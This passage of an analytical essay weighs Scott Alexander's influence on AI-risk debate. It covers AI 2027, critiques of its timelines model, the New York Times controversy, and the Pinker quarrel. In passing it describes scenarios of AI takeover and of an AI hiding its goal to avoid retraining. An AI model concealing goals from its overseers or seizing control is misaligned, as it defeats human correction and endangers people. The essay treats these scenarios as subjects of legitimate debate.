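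Other errors understate Alexander's influence. If someone reads him and then persuades a friend, the friend will probably credit a personal contact. In the Open Philanthropy survey, another person was involved in 36% of first encounters, and some of those people may well have been readers of the blog. The survey was also designed to reach people who had become involved fairly recently, and most of the influence it recorded dates from 2015 to 2018. It would have missed many people who became involved through Alexander's earliest posts, and everyone who has become involved since the survey.

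### *AI 2027* and its readers in government

The clearest evidence that Alexander's work has reached a senior politician concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario he and four co-authors published on a separate website in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate more and more of their own research while the United States and China race each other. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI kills humanity and one in which people slow down in time to keep control.

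Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They scrapped their first version of the story. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players acted out how events might unfold, and got comments from more than 100 people. Alexander volunteered to rewrite the team's material in a more engaging style, much as he had done with technical ideas in his explainers. A good part of the scenario's appeal is presumably due to him.

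In May 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by a guest Douthat had recently interviewed, a reference to Kokotajlo and AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. That problem is also central to AI 2027, but it was a common worry in Washington long before the scenario was published in April 2025, and Vance didn't say that the paper had changed his mind.

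There is little evidence that politicians or their advisers read the blog itself and take their views on AI from it. Vance's remark concerns a document that Alexander helped to write, but that document had its own website and a great deal of press coverage. The published results of the surveys of effective altruists don't separate out people who work in government.

Readers of the scenario, Vance included, may also have paid more attention to the story than to the forecasts behind it, which drew serious criticism. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model behind its dates. The model tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In one important version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes four and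 a half, and the total time for endless doublings is

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

This assumption implies that AI will be able to handle tasks of any length within 50 months, however short the tasks it can handle at the start. Titotal showed that drastic changes to AI's starting ability therefore barely moved the predicted date, and argued that the authors had little evidence for such a curve.

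Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted and corrected some of the errors titotal had found, but he defended growth that speeds up over time. He argued that an AI that can do year-long tasks may need few new skills to do two-year ones, whereas going from one hour to two may take more. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't establish that each doubling should be 10% faster, and the forecast depended heavily on that number.

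The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, built a new model in December 2025 that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the original had. Within a year, the forecasters had moved back toward their early dates. "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless a substantial deliberate slowdown prevents it. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one leading company, which is a better basis for a forecast than the curve titotal attacked. If they are right, the scenario Vance read in 2025 had roughly correct dates, although the model behind those dates was a poor reason to believe them.

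## What critics say and how they are answered

Most of the blog's critics agree that it has influence but doubt that the influence has been good. Some object to other ideas Alexander has discussed alongside AI, and some to the movement around him. Others think his argument about AI is wrong, or that it suits the companies building AI.

### The New York Times and the company the blog kept

Alexander took Slate Star Codex down in 2020 because Cade Metz, a technology reporter for the New York Times, planned to publish Alexander's real name in an article. Alexander had wanted to keep his psychiatric patients apart from his readers. He then left his clinic, opened his own practice and began blogging under his real name, so it was no longer a secret when the article came out in February 2021.

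*Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (Metz, 2021) presented the blog as a way to understand how many technology leaders think. If those leaders took ideas from Alexander, it mattered whom else he took seriously. Metz wrote that Alexander had once "aligned himself" with Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his views on race and IQ. Metz also wrote that Alexander had linked to Nick Land, a thinker in the anti-democratic movement called neoreaction, and had compared some feminists to Voldemort.

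A serious criticism is that Alexander is good at making strange ideas sound reasonable, and that this skill works as well for neoreaction as for mesa-optimizers. In 2013 he published a long, sympathetic summary of neoreactionary thought. He published a long rebuttal later that year, but not everyone who read the summary will have read the rebuttal.

Alexander replied in a statement on the blog that he had agreed with Murray about poverty, and that the article implied he agreed with Murray about race. Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, went through the charges one by one. He had spent many hours helping Metz with the story and was unhappy with the result. Alexander had endorsed Murray's positions on a universal basic income and "hereditarian leftism", which Aaronson considers progressive and unrelated to race. Land was known mainly for odd writing about AI and philosophy when Alexander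 linked to him. Aaronson complained that the Times made Alexander look sinister through its choice of words and by leaving out facts like these, though he did not accuse it of printing anything false.

These are good answers to the specific charges, but they leave open what Alexander thinks about race. David Thorstad, a philosophy professor who writes a blog critical of effective altruism, took up that question in 2024. His series on "human biodiversity", a modern form of what is often called race science, includes an essay on how Alexander has engaged with it on both blogs. Someone shared the essay on the EA Forum, and in that thread, *Human Biodiversity Part 4 Astral Codex Ten*, a commenter asked why Alexander had reviewed a book by the commentator Richard Hanania without mentioning Hanania's "past and recent racism". The commenter also wondered why Alexander didn't say so if he had changed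 his mind, since that shouldn't hurt him socially.

Readers who want Alexander to be as clear about race as he has been about AI aren't asking for anything unusual. After someone misread his opinions on AI, he listed them with probabilities. Still, silence is weak evidence of what anyone believes, and some writers refuse on principle to disown views on demand.

Aaronson also argued that the Times had ignored readers who moved the other way. He said Alexander had talked some readers out of voting for Trump by treating right-wing views more charitably than many liberals would, but Aaronson gave no numbers. Trump's low ratings in the 2025 reader survey suggest that the blog has not attracted a pro-Trump audience, though opinions of Trump are a poor guide to beliefs about race.

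The writer Tanner Greer, in *The Framers and the Framed*, thought the Times had exaggerated the rationalists' influence in Silicon Valley. He suggested it did so because naming a psychiatrist against his wishes is much easier to justify if he is powerful than if he just has a handful of billionaires and a few dozen academics among his readers. But Greer rejected the claim that the article was a "hit job". He quoted Elizabeth Spiers, who had defended the Times by pointing out that most people there didn't know the blog existed. Greer blamed a reporter with little time who had fitted an unfamiliar group into a familiar story.

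Even Spiers called the blog influential in "a small but powerful corner of the tech industry", but nobody in the dispute measured its influence. If Alexander's posts could move people into AI safety, as his admirers say, they could also have moved people toward Murray or Land. Still, the critics have not produced a case in which racial or reactionary ideas reached AI research or policy through the blog. A likelier harm to AI safety is that the blog's association with these ideas put some people off the subject.

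### A closed movement, or a religion

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation against seven ideologies they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies descend from twentieth-century eugenics and now drive the race to build AGI. They also argue that people who promise a utopia and people who warn of extinction belong to the same movement, and that both distract from the harm AI is already doing. Gebru and Torres would rather engineers built narrower systems for defined purposes, which can be tested properly.

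Two of the seven movements are closely tied to Alexander's blog, so the charge covers him even though it is mainly aimed at others. The history matters less than Gebru and Torres suggest, because an idea with an ugly history can still be true. The label also groups people who want superintelligence as soon as possible with people who would like to stop it. But Gebru and Torres are right that both camps assume very capable AI is coming and will matter more than almost anything else. A reader who gets most of their AI coverage from Alexander will probably absorb that assumption before hearing a case against it.

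Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist with very different politics, has reached a similar view. In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted him as saying that people who worry about AI overlap with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities and share a "bad epistemic habit" with them. He said they start with a few assumptions and then reason abstractly, adding one doubtful assumption after another.

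This is a fair warning, and simple arithmetic shows how far it goes. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

If a chain of argument has five links, each 50% likely given the earlier ones, the whole chain is about 3% likely. So people should be less confident in a long chain than in its individual links. But a chain's length doesn't make the danger negligible, and more than one chain may lead to disaster. Critics need to identify weak links, as Pinker tried to do in 2026.

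Metz returned to the subject in August 2025 with an article called "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". He wrote of the rationalists' "near-religious" concerns about AI, and in an audio commentary he said their argument was based on faith. A rationalist who interviewed him that month objected that an uncertain argument about probabilities is not a leap of faith. The rationalist pointed to measurements showing that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. He also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who fears the technology and clearly did not get his views from a rationalist blog.

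Metz answered that trends can stop, that many experts disagree with Hinton, and that nobody knew how to get from the AI of the time to a machine that could destroy humanity. These are reasonable doubts about an open scientific question, but "faith" is a poor word for one side of it. He was more convincing when he said that this community had driven much of what was happening in AI and that his readers needed to know about it.

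People who like the movement give better evidence that it is closed. In his defence of Alexander, Aaronson said he would probably never join the rationalists because they want to form "walled gardens" where they can say things that might get them fired if said elsewhere. The economist Tyler Cowen, who called himself a big fan of Alexander, complained in *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that Alexander's reply to him on AI was a "gross misrepresentation". Cowen had argued partly from history. He thought that AI was coming regardless, that China made restraint harder, and that AI might have to advance further before people could make it safe. He also cited Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that no one can put odds on. Cowen felt that Alexander had ignored most of this and had too narrow an idea of what counts as rational.

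Cowen was judging a reply to himself, so his complaint isn't neutral. But it does describe a real risk in Alexander's method, since a writer who makes an opponent's case clear and easy to answer may leave out the parts that don't fit. Alexander did later take up at least Cowen's point about China, in *AI 2027*. He also publicises good objections to his own posts, which a closed sect doesn't usually do. He did this when a reader found a flaw in the biological anchors forecast. But that reader was arguing about how to estimate a date, and the community can accept that kind of objection much more easily than Cowen's doubt that such estimates make sense.

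### The quarrel with Steven Pinker

On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, with money at stake. He wrote that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He argued that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever insults, and that the result depends on who is in the audience. He was happy to see people bet on their beliefs, but thought they should bet on checkable predictions.

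In the letter, Pinker argued that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that grows from animals to dull humans to smart humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that however clever it is, it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he needs only the ordinary meaning of the word "intelligence". In that sense, he argued, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass humans. He accepted that progress will eventually level off, but saw no good reason to expect this to happen just below the human level.

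Alexander also went through Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had taken opposite sides in an argument about GPT-3 that also involved the psychologist Gary Marcus and others. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, and he and Alexander by what it could do. One blunder was failing to count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander expected larger models to get past such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. By October 2026, Alexander had reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

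Alexander then defended the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found the same pattern in rats, primates and birds. It also seems to hold across generations of AI. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

The AI comparison proves less than it seems to, because newer models have had more data and computing power and might improve at everything for that reason. But Alexander's argument only requires that the skills keep rising together, whatever the cause, and Pinker's guesses about that look worse now than when he made them. Pinker's argument about experiments has held up better. An AI can solve a mathematical problem by thinking, but to design a working weapon or factory it would probably have to run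 physical tests, which take time and which people might notice. This makes the fastest catastrophes less likely, though it doesn't rule out slower ones.

Pinker also doubts that a more intelligent machine would want power. The AI in Alexander's explainers starts without that ambition. His strawberry-picking robot has a trivial goal, which it hides because retraining would interfere with it. Pinker's doubt is a good reply to people who assume that every clever being wants to rule. To answer Alexander, he would have to show that training won't produce goals the designers didn't intend, or that such goals will stay too small and short-term to matter.

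Pinker and Alexander also disagree about how far AI's dependence on people protects humanity. Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, reports that Pinker thinks people are safer because AI needs the chips and electricity they provide. Alexander expects people to hand over control of that supply. Dependence does protect people while it lasts. *AI 2027* already allows for this, because its AI kills humanity only after it has covered the prairies with its own factories and solar panels. Whether people would let it build them depends more on politics and business than on intelligence.

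*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a much longer essay published on November 23, quotes the same passage but gets its date wrong. Pinker notes that Alexander has given no date for extinction, but adds that the authors' most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks away. The passage puts the killing in mid-2030. The authors chose 2027 as the most likely year for AI to reach the level at which their story takes off.

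According to Robbins, he is more persuasive about Alexander's probabilities, which he calls "moods with decimal points". Alexander has partly admitted this about his own 20%. But a government deciding how much to spend on prevention still has to judge how likely the danger is, even without stating a number, and it would reasonably spend more if the danger felt like one in five than if it felt like one in a thousand.

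Admirers often praise the blog for its charity toward opponents, and Aaronson listed charity and self-doubt among the reasons it became popular. Alexander showed much less of either in his letter to Pinker. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he had not proposed the debate to seek truth. He would have liked to read Pinker's words aloud on a stage, ask "Really?" after each sentence, and watch him squirm. He promised to answer the arguments first and attack Pinker's honour afterwards.

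Alexander had some grounds for annoyance. He accused Pinker of making or boosting claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Pinker said the accusation puzzled him and denied ever calling Alexander names. He apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but still called most doom scenarios preposterous. Someone undecided about AI would probably have found Pinker's letter more inviting than Alexander's piece, even though Alexander had the better argument about progress. Pinker was still giving space to the insult seven weeks later, when he headed the first part of his November essay "Really? Really?"

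Robbins thought that the public would see a frightened man and a calm man without learning what they disagreed about. She says both agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. This overstates the agreement, since she also reports that Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research fails. Through the quarrel, Alexander's readers did at least see the case against him in Pinker's words. Pinker was still making that case on November 27, when Shermer (2026) had him as a podcast guest in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*.

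### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Other critics focus more on who gains from the argument than on whether it is right. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the story that AI could destroy humanity one "imposed by the AI industry itself". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep the world safe from it. If so, Alexander's writing has given AI companies free publicity.

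*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds to critics who say AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms such as plagiarism, or to win rules that shut out smaller competitors. Alexander considers all three claims clearly false. His main evidence is that people outside the companies are just as worried.

He cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. He says most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, and the question covered outcomes short of extinction.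 But it is hard to explain as marketing the answers of hundreds of academics who have nothing to sell.

Alexander's list of worried individuals includes Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. He says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though he has just explained that Hinton left Google in 2023 to give his warnings. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and isn't worried, which counts against the idea that fear is good for business. Other people on the list gave up a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although doing so could have cost him $2 million in shares. These examples show that the fear is often sincere, but not that it is equally common inside and outside the companies, because Alexander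 picked people who were worried.

Alexander also points out that some AI company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, and the record of that conversation is 62 pages long. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei hired Page Hedley as an adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body to avoid an arms race. He later told The New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept bringing the discussion back to how the company could raise money and win.

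This is strong evidence against a plot, but O'Sullivan's charge doesn't depend on one. People can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and conclude that they had better build it before someone careless does. In 2021 the Times said much the same of Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind, and Aaronson objected that it made a concern for safety sound sinister. Amodei's career fits the pattern, since he was worried about superintelligence years before he co-founded a company that now builds some of the most capable AI.

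Alexander has spent a decade spreading worry about AI, and some of the people he persuaded may have sped up the technology he wanted them to make safe. This criticism is more uncomfortable for him than the charge of a corporate plot, but the evidence for it is as weak as the evidence for the blog's good effects. Amodei's recorded conversation in 2013 was with Yudkowsky and his circle, and no founder of a leading AI company is known to have said that one of Alexander's posts led them to start it.
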